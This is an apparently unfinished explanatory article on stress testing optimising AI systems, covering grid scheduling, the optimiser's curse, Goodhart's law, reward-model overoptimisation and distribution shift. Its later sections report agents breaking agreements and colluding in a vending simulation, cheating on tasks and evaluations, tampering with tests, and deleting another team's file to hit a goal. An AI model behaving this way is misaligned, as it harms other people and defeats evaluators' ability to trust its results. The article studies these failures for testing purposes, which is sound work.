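# Stress testing AI optimisation systems under distribution shift and adversarial interaction

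## What it means to stress test a system that optimises

A stress test deliberately puts a system under conditions harsher or stranger than normal operation to find how and where it fails. Engineers park loaded lorries on a new bridge, and bank regulators calculate what a deep recession would do to a lender. In artificial intelligence, stress testing matters most for software that acts, such as programs that schedule power stations, trade shares or run a shop. These programs are optimising systems, which are AI systems that select actions or outputs to score well on an objective, a number such as cost or profit.

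### Three forms of optimising system

Many optimising systems, including those that schedule electricity grids, join a forecast to an optimiser. In the wholesale markets described in *Energy Markets*, by the US energy regulator FERC, a grid operator forecasts the next day's demand and chooses the lowest-cost mix of resources that can meet it. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, also schedules a reserve in case it loses a generator. Operators must decide early because large generators need notice to start and must then run for a minimum time. Power engineers call this decision unit commitment. In *Operations Research Meets AI*, Tang (2026) formulates it as choosing which generators to turn on and how much each should produce, within operating limits, to minimise total cost. A scheduler that forecasts demand and picks the cheapest set of generators able to meet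 it is simple enough to follow by hand, and it illustrates most of the ideas in stress testing.

Reinforcement learning replaces the solver with a trained policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does next. The policy acts in a simulator, receives a reward and adjusts. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, trained such policies to schedule 51 generators over 72 hours on a model of the Irish grid. Policies trained from scratch kept about twice as many generators running as the best schedule did, at 39 to 64% higher cost. The researchers traced much of the excess to the training. A policy in training tries random actions, some of which switch off a generator that the grid needs, so it learns to keep spare generators running as insurance and continues to do so after the random actions stop.

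A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps using software tools, often in pursuit of a measured outcome. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, put one in charge of a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. In the instructions Anthropic published, the agent's task is to generate profits, and it goes bankrupt if its balance drops below $0.

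### The basic terms, on a grid with three generators

In a small invented grid, generator A can produce 600 megawatts (MW) at $20 per megawatt-hour, B can produce 400 MW at $40, and C can produce 300 MW at $90 but needs several hours' notice. The forecast for six o'clock is 950 MW, so the scheduler commits A and B, at a planned cost of $26,000 for the hour. Demand turns out to be 1,050 MW. A and B can supply only 1,000 MW, so 50 MW of demand goes unserved.

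The *objective* is the cost that the scheduler minimises. In Pramita and O'Sullivan's version, it is the sum of fuel costs, start-up costs and two penalties: $12,533 for each megawatt-hour of unserved demand and $500 for each megawatt-hour of surplus. At that price, the missing 50 megawatt-hours cost $626,650, about 24 times the planned bill. If demand had been 100 MW below the forecast instead of above it, the scheduler would have turned B down and saved $4,000. Because shortage costs so much more than surplus, the cheapest plan prepares for a cautious point in the range of forecasts rather than the average, as *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026) explains for wind and solar power. The $12,533 penalty is a stand-in for what a power cut does to a hospital or a factory. A measurable score that a system optimises in place of what its owners want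 is called a *proxy objective*.

The *policy* is whatever turns observations into actions. In a trained scheduler, it is a neural network. In the three-generator example, it is the forecasting model and the solver together.

A *specification* is a stated condition that the system fails if it violates. Pramita and O'Sullivan required unserved energy to stay below 1 megawatt-hour over the three days. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from aviation, where two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. A system can do well on its objective and badly on its specification. Pramita and O'Sullivan tried a simple rule that switches on the cheapest generators until their capacity matches demand. It cost 1.6% more in fuel and start-ups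 than the best schedule and served 99.84% of demand, but met the specification in only 19 of 100 test cases.

Specifications for language-model agents often concern conduct. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) ties an agent's performance to a business indicator and tests whether the agent breaks ethical, legal or safety constraints to raise that indicator.

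A *disturbance* is anything the tester varies to stress the system. For the scheduler, that could be demand, cloud cover, a broken generator or a plant owner's asking price. The *system under test* is the whole arrangement, including the forecasting model, the weather feed, the solver and the fallback rule for days when the solver runs out of time.

Where the tester draws that boundary affects the result. Pramita and O'Sullivan took the solver's own on/off schedules and ran them through two different programs for setting each generator's hourly output. The specification was broken in 20 of 100 cases with a program that considered only the current hour, and in none with a program that looked four hours ahead. A test of the on/off schedules alone would have missed those 20 failures.

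### What a held-out test guarantees

Developers usually evaluate a model on held-out data, which they set aside at random before training. Training and test examples then come from the same probability distribution, P, and the test score estimates the average error on P. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from P. The contract doesn't cover performance on particular kinds of cases within P, or on data from other distributions. A demand forecaster whose records include few heatwaves can have a low average error while being badly wrong in every heatwave. An optimiser that uses its forecasts makes this worse, since it favours plans that forecast errors make look cheap.

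D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with identical data, code and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training. On held-out images, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which classifiers would cope best with pixelation. The wider spread means that the developers' usual test could not tell apart models that would behave quite differently in use, whereas the drop in average accuracy might only mean that pixelated images are hard.

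Models that do better on one dataset often do better on others too. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes an experiment in which researchers retrained the main image-recognition designs of the past decade on a deliberately different, noisy dataset. The designs ranked in the same order, but their accuracy figures did not carry over. A held-out score can therefore help someone choose between models, but an operator who wants to know how often the power will go out needs the figure itself to hold on new data.

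Even the ranking of models can fail for part of the data. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports on MIT researchers who compared thousands of models across settings, including chest X-rays from different hospitals. The model with the best average in one setting could be the worst on 6 to 75% of the data in another, and a high overall average at the second hospital hid the problem.

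In an optimising system, more accurate forecasts also do not always lead to better decisions. *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (2026) compares two ways of training the forecaster for a small grid with a battery, minimising either statistical error or the resulting operating cost. Training on cost saved 3.78% in normal conditions and 30.60% when the connection to the main grid was constrained. Testing only in normal conditions would have made the choice of training method seem much less important.

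### Benchmarks, red teams and proofs

Stress testing overlaps with three other practices, and people often use the names loosely.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common score, which lets people compare systems. The benchmark Pramita and O'Sullivan used gives every scheduler the same generators and cost data, and assumes perfect knowledge of future demand, wind and sunshine. A high score on it is good evidence that a system can schedule generators, but no evidence that it can cope with a wrong forecast. To stress test the same scheduler, a tester might keep the generators fixed, raise evening demand 10% above the forecast and look for unserved energy. A benchmark can also include stressful conditions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark that scores language-model agents on their bank balance after a simulated year of running a vending machine, and its designers built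 in failed deliveries and dishonest suppliers.

D'Amour and colleagues divide stress tests of predictive models into three types, all of which apply to the scheduler's demand forecaster. A stratified test scores subgroups separately, such as weekday evenings and Sunday mornings. A shifted test uses examples from a new distribution, such as a year with twice as many electric cars. In a contrastive test, the tester alters one input and checks that the output changes as it should. On a hot day, for example, a forecast of even hotter weather should not lower predicted demand.

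In red teaming, people (or other AI models) improvise as an attacker or a careless user. A red team working on the scheduler might play a plant owner who declares a cheap generator out of service on a day when supply is tight, so that the owner's expensive one sets the price. This produces a list of attacks that worked, but its length depends on the team's skill and patience, so it is a poor guide to how often such attacks would happen. A stress test can also use events that involve no bad intentions, such as a storm.

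Formal verification is mathematical proof that a specification holds for every disturbance that a model of the system allows. On the three-generator grid the proof takes one line: A and B together can produce 1,000 MW, so no demand up to 1,000 MW goes unserved while both are running. The result may not hold if either generator fails, because a proof covers only what the model includes. Corso and colleagues explained in their 2020 survey that a proof also has to account for every possible course of events, and that the effort grows quickly with the size of the system. Researchers had verified properties of small neural networks by analysing the weights, but the survey team judged networks with millions of weights generally too large for this method. For large systems, they wrote, the usual alternative is to treat the system as a black box, feed it disturbances and watch the outcome.

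### Can it fail, how, and how often?

Corso and colleagues call this kind of investigation safety validation, which they define as checking whether a system satisfies a safety property in the setting where it will operate. They reduce it to three questions. In these questions, *x* is a sequence of disturbances, *f*(*x*) is what happens when the system encounters them, ψ is the set of outcomes that satisfy the specification, and *p*(*x*) is the probability of the sequence.

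- Can the system fail? Find any *x* for which *f*(*x*) lies outside ψ. The technical name for this search is falsification.
- What is its most likely failure? Among all the *x* that cause failure, find the one with the largest *p*(*x*).
- How often will it fail? Add up *p*(*x*) over every *x* that causes failure.

The small grid example illustrates all three answers. Suppose demand exceeds the forecast by 100 MW in 5% of hours, generator B breaks down in 1% of hours, and the two events are independent. Generators A and B are committed, and C cannot start in time.

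| Demand | Generator B | Probability | Unserved demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 MW | running | 94.05% | none |
| 1,050 MW | running | 4.95% | 50 MW |
| 950 MW | broken | 0.95% | 350 MW |
| 1,050 MW | broken | 0.05% | 450 MW |

Any of the lower three rows shows that the system can fail. A falsification search might well return the bottom row, a real failure that occurs in only 1 hour out of 2,000. The failure rate is the sum of the three rows, 4.95% + 0.95% + 0.05% = 5.95% of hours. The most likely failure, high demand with B running, is also the mildest here, so an operator who asked only about likelihood would get a poor idea of the danger.

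Falsification requires a simulator and a specification. The other two questions also require *p*(*x*), which someone has to estimate from records or expert judgement. Falsification is often enough for an engineer looking for defects, but certification usually depends on the failure rate.

Real cases have far too many disturbance sequences to list in a table. A 72-hour schedule with four possible outcomes an hour has 4⁷² of them, roughly 2 followed by 43 zeros. Testers therefore rely on search algorithms to find failures and on special sampling methods to estimate how rare those failures are.

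### Three sources of stress

Disturbances reach a system in different ways, and the difference affects how to test for them.

Distribution shift occurs when the data a system meets in deployment no longer follow the same probability distribution as its training data, for example because households install heat pumps and winter demand rises. These changes don't depend on what the scheduler does, so a tester can write down the new conditions in advance and test the scheduler under them.

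Several things can also change at once. A heatwave raises demand and, on the same afternoon, makes generators more likely to break down. Each change might be familiar from past data, and the scheduler might survive either alone, but the combination is new, and tests that vary one disturbance at a time never cover it. The 0.05% in the bottom row of the table came from multiplying 5% by 1%, which is correct only if the events are independent. If they have a common cause (a single event that makes several components fail together), the true probability could be many times higher.

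An adversary is a party that chooses its behaviour in response to the system, to gain from it or harm it. (Corso and colleagues use the word for the tester's own search procedure, which need not involve anyone hostile.) In July 2026 Andon Labs had three language-model agents run competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, after breaking 11 agreements. A rival that kept its word faced these disturbances only because it could be relied on to do so. Unlike a heatwave, a competitor may well get worse because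 the scheduler is unprepared for it, and once the owner closes one gap the competitor can look for another. A fixed list of test cases therefore goes out of date faster against adversaries than against weather.

Some of these conditions are easiest to create through fault injection, in which the tester introduces a fault at a chosen point, such as a frozen reading in the wind-speed feed, and observes what happens.

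## How optimisation finds the errors in its own objective

An optimising system can also fail without any outside disturbance, such as weather, a breakdown or a rival. It compares many options using an imperfect estimate of their worth and takes the one that looks best. An option can look best because it is good or because the estimate errs in its favour, and a longer search gives the system more chances to choose an overrated option.

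### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a scheduler has an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) of the value of each of several plans. If it chooses the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will still be too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Here, W is the plan with the highest estimate and B is the plan that is truly best.

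- W's estimate minus W's true value is at least W's estimate minus B's true value, because no plan is truly better than B.
- That difference is at least B's estimate minus B's true value, because no plan has a higher estimate than W.
- B is the same plan however the estimates fall, so its error averages zero. W's error therefore averages zero or more.

The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when all *n* plans are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. The winner's error is then the largest of *n* random draws. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that one draw falls below *x*, all *n* fall below *x* with probability *F*(*x*)ⁿ. Writing *f* for the probability density of a single draw, the average of the largest is

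∫ *x* · *n* · *F*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ · *f*(*x*) d*x*.

If all plans have the same true cost and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the lowest estimate will on average be too low by 1.54σ for 10 plans, 2.51σ for 100 and 3.24σ for 1,000. For example, if a scheduler compares 100 plans that would each cost $600,000, with a standard error of $10,000 on each estimate, it will pick one that appears to cost about $575,000, but the operator will still pay $600,000.

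The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ in true value. With three options whose true values lie one σ apart, the option with the highest estimate is overestimated by 0.54σ on average and is the best option 73% of the time. The 2006 paper gave 0.22σ for this case. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* traced the lower figure to a faulty simulation, but that figure still circulates, including in Ben-Haim's notes.

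Errors also distort the choice of plan less when they affect every plan equally. If the scheduler underestimates a tax that adds the same amount to every plan's cost, no plan gains an advantage. A low demand forecast also affects every plan, but it makes those with no spare capacity look better than they are, because they can't meet the higher actual demand as a plan with plenty of spare capacity can.

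The problem is worse when some cost estimates are less accurate than others, because the scheduler then favours the plans with the least accurate estimates. Suppose 50 plans use familiar generators, and their cost estimates have a standard error of $2,000. Another 50 use new generators, and their estimates have a standard error of $20,000. If all 100 plans would actually cost the same, the plan with the lowest estimate will almost always be one that uses new generators, and its estimate will be about $45,000 too low.

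Optimisation also finds errors in estimates of risk. Suppose ten generators each break down in 1% of hours, independently, and each has 200 hours of records. Each generator has a 13% chance of showing no breakdowns in its records, and there is a 76% chance that at least one of the ten shows none. A scheduler that relies on the records alone will treat such a generator as perfectly reliable and build its cheapest plan around it, with no reserve. An audit of all ten breakdown estimates would find no bias on average, but the plan depends on the estimate that most understates the risk.

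Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the optimiser's curse for optimisers that work from a sample of past data. The lowest average cost such an optimiser can find on the sample is, on average, lower than the lowest it could achieve in reality. They connect this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model does better on its training data than on new data.

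Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If the plans' true values have standard deviation τ and the estimates have error σ, the scheduler should multiply each plan's apparent advantage by τ²/(τ² + σ²). Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions this requires. Liu and colleagues study an alternative, distributionally robust optimisation, which requires somebody to choose a distance from the data and then picks the plan with the lowest cost under the worst probability distribution within that distance.

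### Goodhart's law

The curse occurs even when the estimates are unbiased. A proxy objective adds a second problem, because it measures something other than what the owners want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen.

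In the *regressional* variant, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for favourable noise. The generator with the lucky record is an example.

In the *extremal* variant, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range of conditions but not outside it. For example, records might show that reducing spare capacity from 30% to 15% saved money and caused no power cuts. An optimiser that extrapolates from these records might reduce it to 1%, which would be a distribution shift caused by the system's own choices.

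The *causal* variant arises when acting on the proxy bypasses whatever linked it to the goal. Days with a large declared reserve may have few power cuts because plenty of generators are in working order. A scheduler rewarded for declared reserve could raise the figure by counting generator C from the small grid, but C cannot start in time to help, so the grid would be no safer.

In the *adversarial* variant, other parties adapt their behaviour to the proxy. A plant owner might quote a low start-up price to win a place in the schedule, then recover the money through other charges.

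More data reduces the regressional error but does little to reduce the causal error, because records from before anyone rewarded declared reserve can't show what a scheduler will do to raise it.

### Rare, large errors

How much harm over-optimisation does depends heavily on the largest errors, meaning the largest gaps between proxy and goal. *On Goodhart's Law, with an Application to Value Alignment* (El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang, 2024) proves a version of this. The harm depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, which is how quickly extreme values become rare. They soon become vanishingly unlikely in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, but remain a real possibility in a heavy-tailed one, such as that of insurance losses from earthquakes.

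An invented example shows the difference. The true quality of plans has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate adds an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. In the first case, there are no other errors. In the second, a data bug affects one plan in 1,000 and inflates its estimate by a huge and widely varying amount. If the search includes any affected plans, it chooses the one with the most inflated estimate, regardless of quality. The third case is the same, except that the affected plans have a true quality of −3, perhaps because the bug hides a missing generator. The table gives the average true quality of the chosen plan.

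| Plans compared | Normal errors only | Rare large errors | Rare large errors that hide harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 | −1.05 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 | −3.00 |

With normal errors, half the winner's apparent advantage is real, so a longer search always helps. The middle case illustrates weak Goodhart, where heavy optimisation of the proxy eventually does no better than picking a plan at random. The last case illustrates strong Goodhart, where heavy optimisation does harm. When the search covers only ten plans, the three cases are almost identical, so a developer who tests with a short search would have no warning.

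Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise. The example supports their claim about the breaking point, since a tester would have to examine thousands of plans just to learn how common the bugs are. Their claim about the default is weaker because it rests largely on the absence of proof that the gap between proxy and intention is harmless. That absence is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the gap is harmful.

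### Over-optimising a reward model

Leo Gao, Jacob Hilton and John Schulman measured the rise and fall of true reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (first released in 2022). Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Its score is a proxy for what people think. Checking with people at every stage would have required a vast number of judgements, so the researchers used a large, fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

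They optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To compare the two, the researchers measured how far each moved the distribution of answers from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is to give the answer than the old one. For best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With *d* = √KL, the gold reward followed these curves:

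- Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it, with separate values for each method. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and then falls, losing its whole gain by twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and also falls after its peak. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score began to fall, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress.

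Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their idealised model, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ√(2 · min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the KL budget, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread of true reward among answers and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. There are two ceilings, and the lower one applies. Both have the form of the optimiser's curse, since the largest of *n* normal draws grows roughly as σ√(2 ln *n*). A budget of *K* allows about as much gain as picking the best of e^*K* answers, but *M* comparisons cannot identify anything much better than the best of about *M*. Optimising far beyond *K* = ln(*pM*) therefore risks chasing the proxy's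 errors. Data is also a slow remedy, as 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raise the data ceiling by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-*n* with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, √(ln *M*) fitted the peak gold reward far better (R² = 0.992) than √*M* did (0.803). Plain ln *M* fitted almost as well (0.990), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(ln *M*) fitted significantly better than ln *M*. These results are strong evidence that the peak grows slowly with *M*, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

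The main correction to the earlier work, for a developer, is that the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data behind the proxy, so an amount that suited one dataset may be wrong for the next. The new law describes the best achievable reward, which levels off but does not fall, so Gao and colleagues' curves remain the better guide to the decline after the peak. Aouad and colleagues also found each peak using the gold model, which a developer working with real human preferences does not have.

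### Penalties for straying from a reference policy

A common reply is that developers already guard against this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard training objective as the average proxy reward minus λ times the KL divergence from a reference model. The reference is usually the model as it was before this stage of training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A grid operator could do something similar by penalising the scheduler for departing from the schedules experienced staff would have drawn up.

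The mathematics supports this reply when errors are light-tailed. If the proxy's errors on the reference model's answers are normal with standard deviation σ, a standard inequality limits the average error of any policy within KL distance *K* to *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2, for every positive *t*. The smallest value of this bound is σ√(2*K*). At *K* = 2, the proxy therefore overrates the policy by at most 2σ on average.

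Heavy-tailed errors remove that protection. Suppose that once in a million answers the reference model produces something that the proxy overrates by 1,000 points. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time has a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.08, but its average proxy score rises by 10 points. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the same divergence could add at most 0.4 points of error. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They also found that the tails of existing reward models were consistent with light-tailed error, which is somewhat reassuring for proxies of that kind.

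For agents, a small divergence can be dangerous even without heavy tails. If a reference model tampers with its tests in 1% of runs, a new policy can do so in half of all runs at a divergence of 1.6. Best-of-12 sampling, which few people would call aggressive optimisation, moves a model about that far.

Gao and colleagues found that, in their setup, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The model ended at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against divergence, and the penalty did not increase the gold reward reached at a given divergence. A penalty is therefore useful for limiting optimisation, but choosing λ requires knowing roughly where gold reward peaks, which can't be determined from the proxy score.

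### Cheating by current agents

In language-model agents, the problem most often appears as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

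Faisal describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It met the measurable goal by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times, so individual rates are uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences near the top of the ranking therefore mean little, but noise of that size can't explain the nearly 80-fold difference between the top and bottom of the ranking.

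*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more in its cybersecurity tests, although every model it analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time. This suggests that more powerful optimisation alone does not explain cheating, and AISI attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. These findings are compatible with Goodhart's law, because general capability is a poor measure of how strongly training optimised a model for a particular flawed score, and developers also train models not to cheat.

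What an agent knows about the scoring also affects how often it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

These are all experiments, and evidence from everyday use is much more limited. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, of which an automated classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks were completed without misbehaviour, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

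### Testing with the optimiser running

Testing the forecasting model alone misses the optimiser's curse. In the example with 100 plans, the average error across all plans is close to zero, but the error on the chosen plan is about $25,000. Testers should run the forecaster and the solver together, record the predicted cost of each chosen plan, and compare it with the plan's cost under real or simulated demand. If chosen plans keep costing more than predicted while randomly selected plans do not, the search is favouring plans whose costs the forecaster underestimates.

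Testers should also vary how hard the system optimises. For a scheduler, they can change the number of plans it compares or the time the solver may run. For a language model, they can change *n* in best-of-*n*, the length of training or the strength of the penalty. They should plot the proxy score and the real outcome at each setting and look for the point where the two diverge. The settings should go well beyond those planned for deployment, because the cases in the table looked alike until the search grew long.

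The real outcome has to be assessed with a measure that the system did not optimise. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how much such a measure can change a result. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. On average the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Explicit rules and a threat of automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though in four models stricter instructions increased it.

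For the scheduler, a suitable measure might be unserved energy in a separate simulator that was not used in its training. For coding agents, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests, an obvious choice, added little to what a language model judge could detect by itself. A hidden test written in the same way as the visible ones may well miss the same problems. It helps more to measure something of a different kind, such as whether another team's files are still there after the agent has finished. It also helps to keep that measure out of training and tuning, since developers who tune against it turn it into another proxy.

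## When deployment data differ from training data

A scheduler can score well on an independent measure of cost and still fail after deployment, because the test covered only the conditions in its data. Weather, customers and fuel prices all change, so a tester has to work out which conditions could change, by how much, and how that would affect the scheduler's decisions.

### Which part of the distribution changes

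Let *x* be what the demand forecaster observes, such as the temperature and the hour, and *y* the demand it has to predict. The training data come from a joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), which gives the probability of every combination. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) · P(*x* | *y*)

Here P(*y* | *x*) means the probability of *y* given *x*.

In *covariate shift*, P(*x*) changes but P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. For example, a warmer climate brings more 35-degree afternoons, but demand on such an afternoon does not change.

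In *label shift*, P(*y*) changes and P(*x* | *y*) stays the same. This usually happens where *y* causes *x*. Suppose a monitor uses a generator's vibrations (*x*) to detect a failing bearing (*y*). As the generators age, more bearings fail, but a failing bearing still vibrates the same way. If the monitor raises the alarm for 90% of failing bearings and 5% of healthy ones, 15% of alarms are real when 1% of bearings are failing, and 67% are real when 10% are. A scheduler that shuts down a generator whenever a fault is more likely than not should therefore ignore a single alarm when the generators are new and act on it when they are old.

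In *concept shift*, P(*y* | *x*) changes. For example, once households have heat pumps, electricity demand on a freezing evening is higher than it used to be on equally cold evenings.

The type of shift determines whether old records are useful for testing. Under covariate shift, the tester can multiply each record's weight by Q(*x*)/P(*x*), where Q is the new distribution. If the forecast error averages 30 MW on ordinary days and 120 MW in heatwaves, an increase in heatwave days from 2% to 10% raises the average error from 31.8 to 39 MW. Reweighting cannot help with the first 42-degree day, because there is no record to reweight. Under concept shift, the old records pair each *x* with an outdated *y*, so the tester needs new data or a simulator that includes the heat pumps.

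### Shifts that the system causes

A system's own output causes some shifts. If a grid operator publishes a forecast that evening demand will come close to the available supply, factories may postpone work, and demand then falls below the forecast. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call predictions *performative* when they influence the outcome they predict. One of their examples is a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually respond to such shifts by retraining on recent data, but the retrained model changes the data again.

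Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be its loss. Two kinds of model are worth distinguishing:

- A *stable* model θ_S has the lowest loss of any model on the data that θ_S itself produces. It minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over *z* drawn from D(θ_S).
- An *optimal* model θ_O has the lowest loss once each model is scored on the data that it would produce. It minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over *z* drawn from D(θ).

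Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature *x* is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ*x*, and the true probability of heads is ½ + μ*x* + εθ*x*. Here μ is the coin's own bias, and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

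With μ = ε = 0.2, repeated retraining gives θ = 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at the stable value of 0.25. When *x* = 1, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which matches how often heads comes up. The optimal model has θ = 0.33 and predicts an 83% chance, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its average loss is still lower, at 0.1833 against 0.1875 for the stable model, because it pushes the coin further from even odds, which makes each toss easier to predict.

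A stable model can mislead testers because the data it induces cannot refute its optimality (*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, 2025). Comparing its forecasts with outcomes will show nothing wrong, even if another model would have done much better. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the stable model is worse than the optimal one by an arbitrarily large margin, and one in which retraining converges on the worst model available.

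Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges quickly if the loss function is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if changing the model changes the data only slightly. They also give conditions under which stable and optimal models are close together, with the distance depending on how strongly the model affects the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to any learning procedure whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Finding the optimum requires much stricter conditions, according to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025). To find out whether a stable forecaster is also a good one, an operator will probably have to deploy different versions, perhaps in different districts, and compare the resulting costs.

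### Held-out places, periods and groups

The simplest test for distribution shift is to train on some places or periods and test on others. A demand forecaster should be tested on whole years or regions excluded from its training data. Testing on randomly selected hours is too easy, because the training data can include three o'clock and five o'clock from the same heatwave as a four o'clock in the test.

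WILDS, a collection of datasets from 2021, helped make this kind of test standard. Its tasks include finding tumours in images from a new hospital and identifying animals photographed by cameras in new locations. Later collections include Wild-Time (2022), which tests models on data from later periods than their training data, and TableShift (2023), which covers tabular data.

A forecaster may score poorly on a held-out region because the region is unfamiliar or because it is hard to forecast. To find out which, the tester can train a second forecaster on data that include the region and score it on fresh records from there. If the second forecaster does just as badly, unfamiliarity did not cause the poor score.

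Developers can use held-out data to test a system only against changes that have already happened somewhere. For example, data from past winters don't show what the grid will face when half of all homes have heat pumps.

### Controlled perturbations

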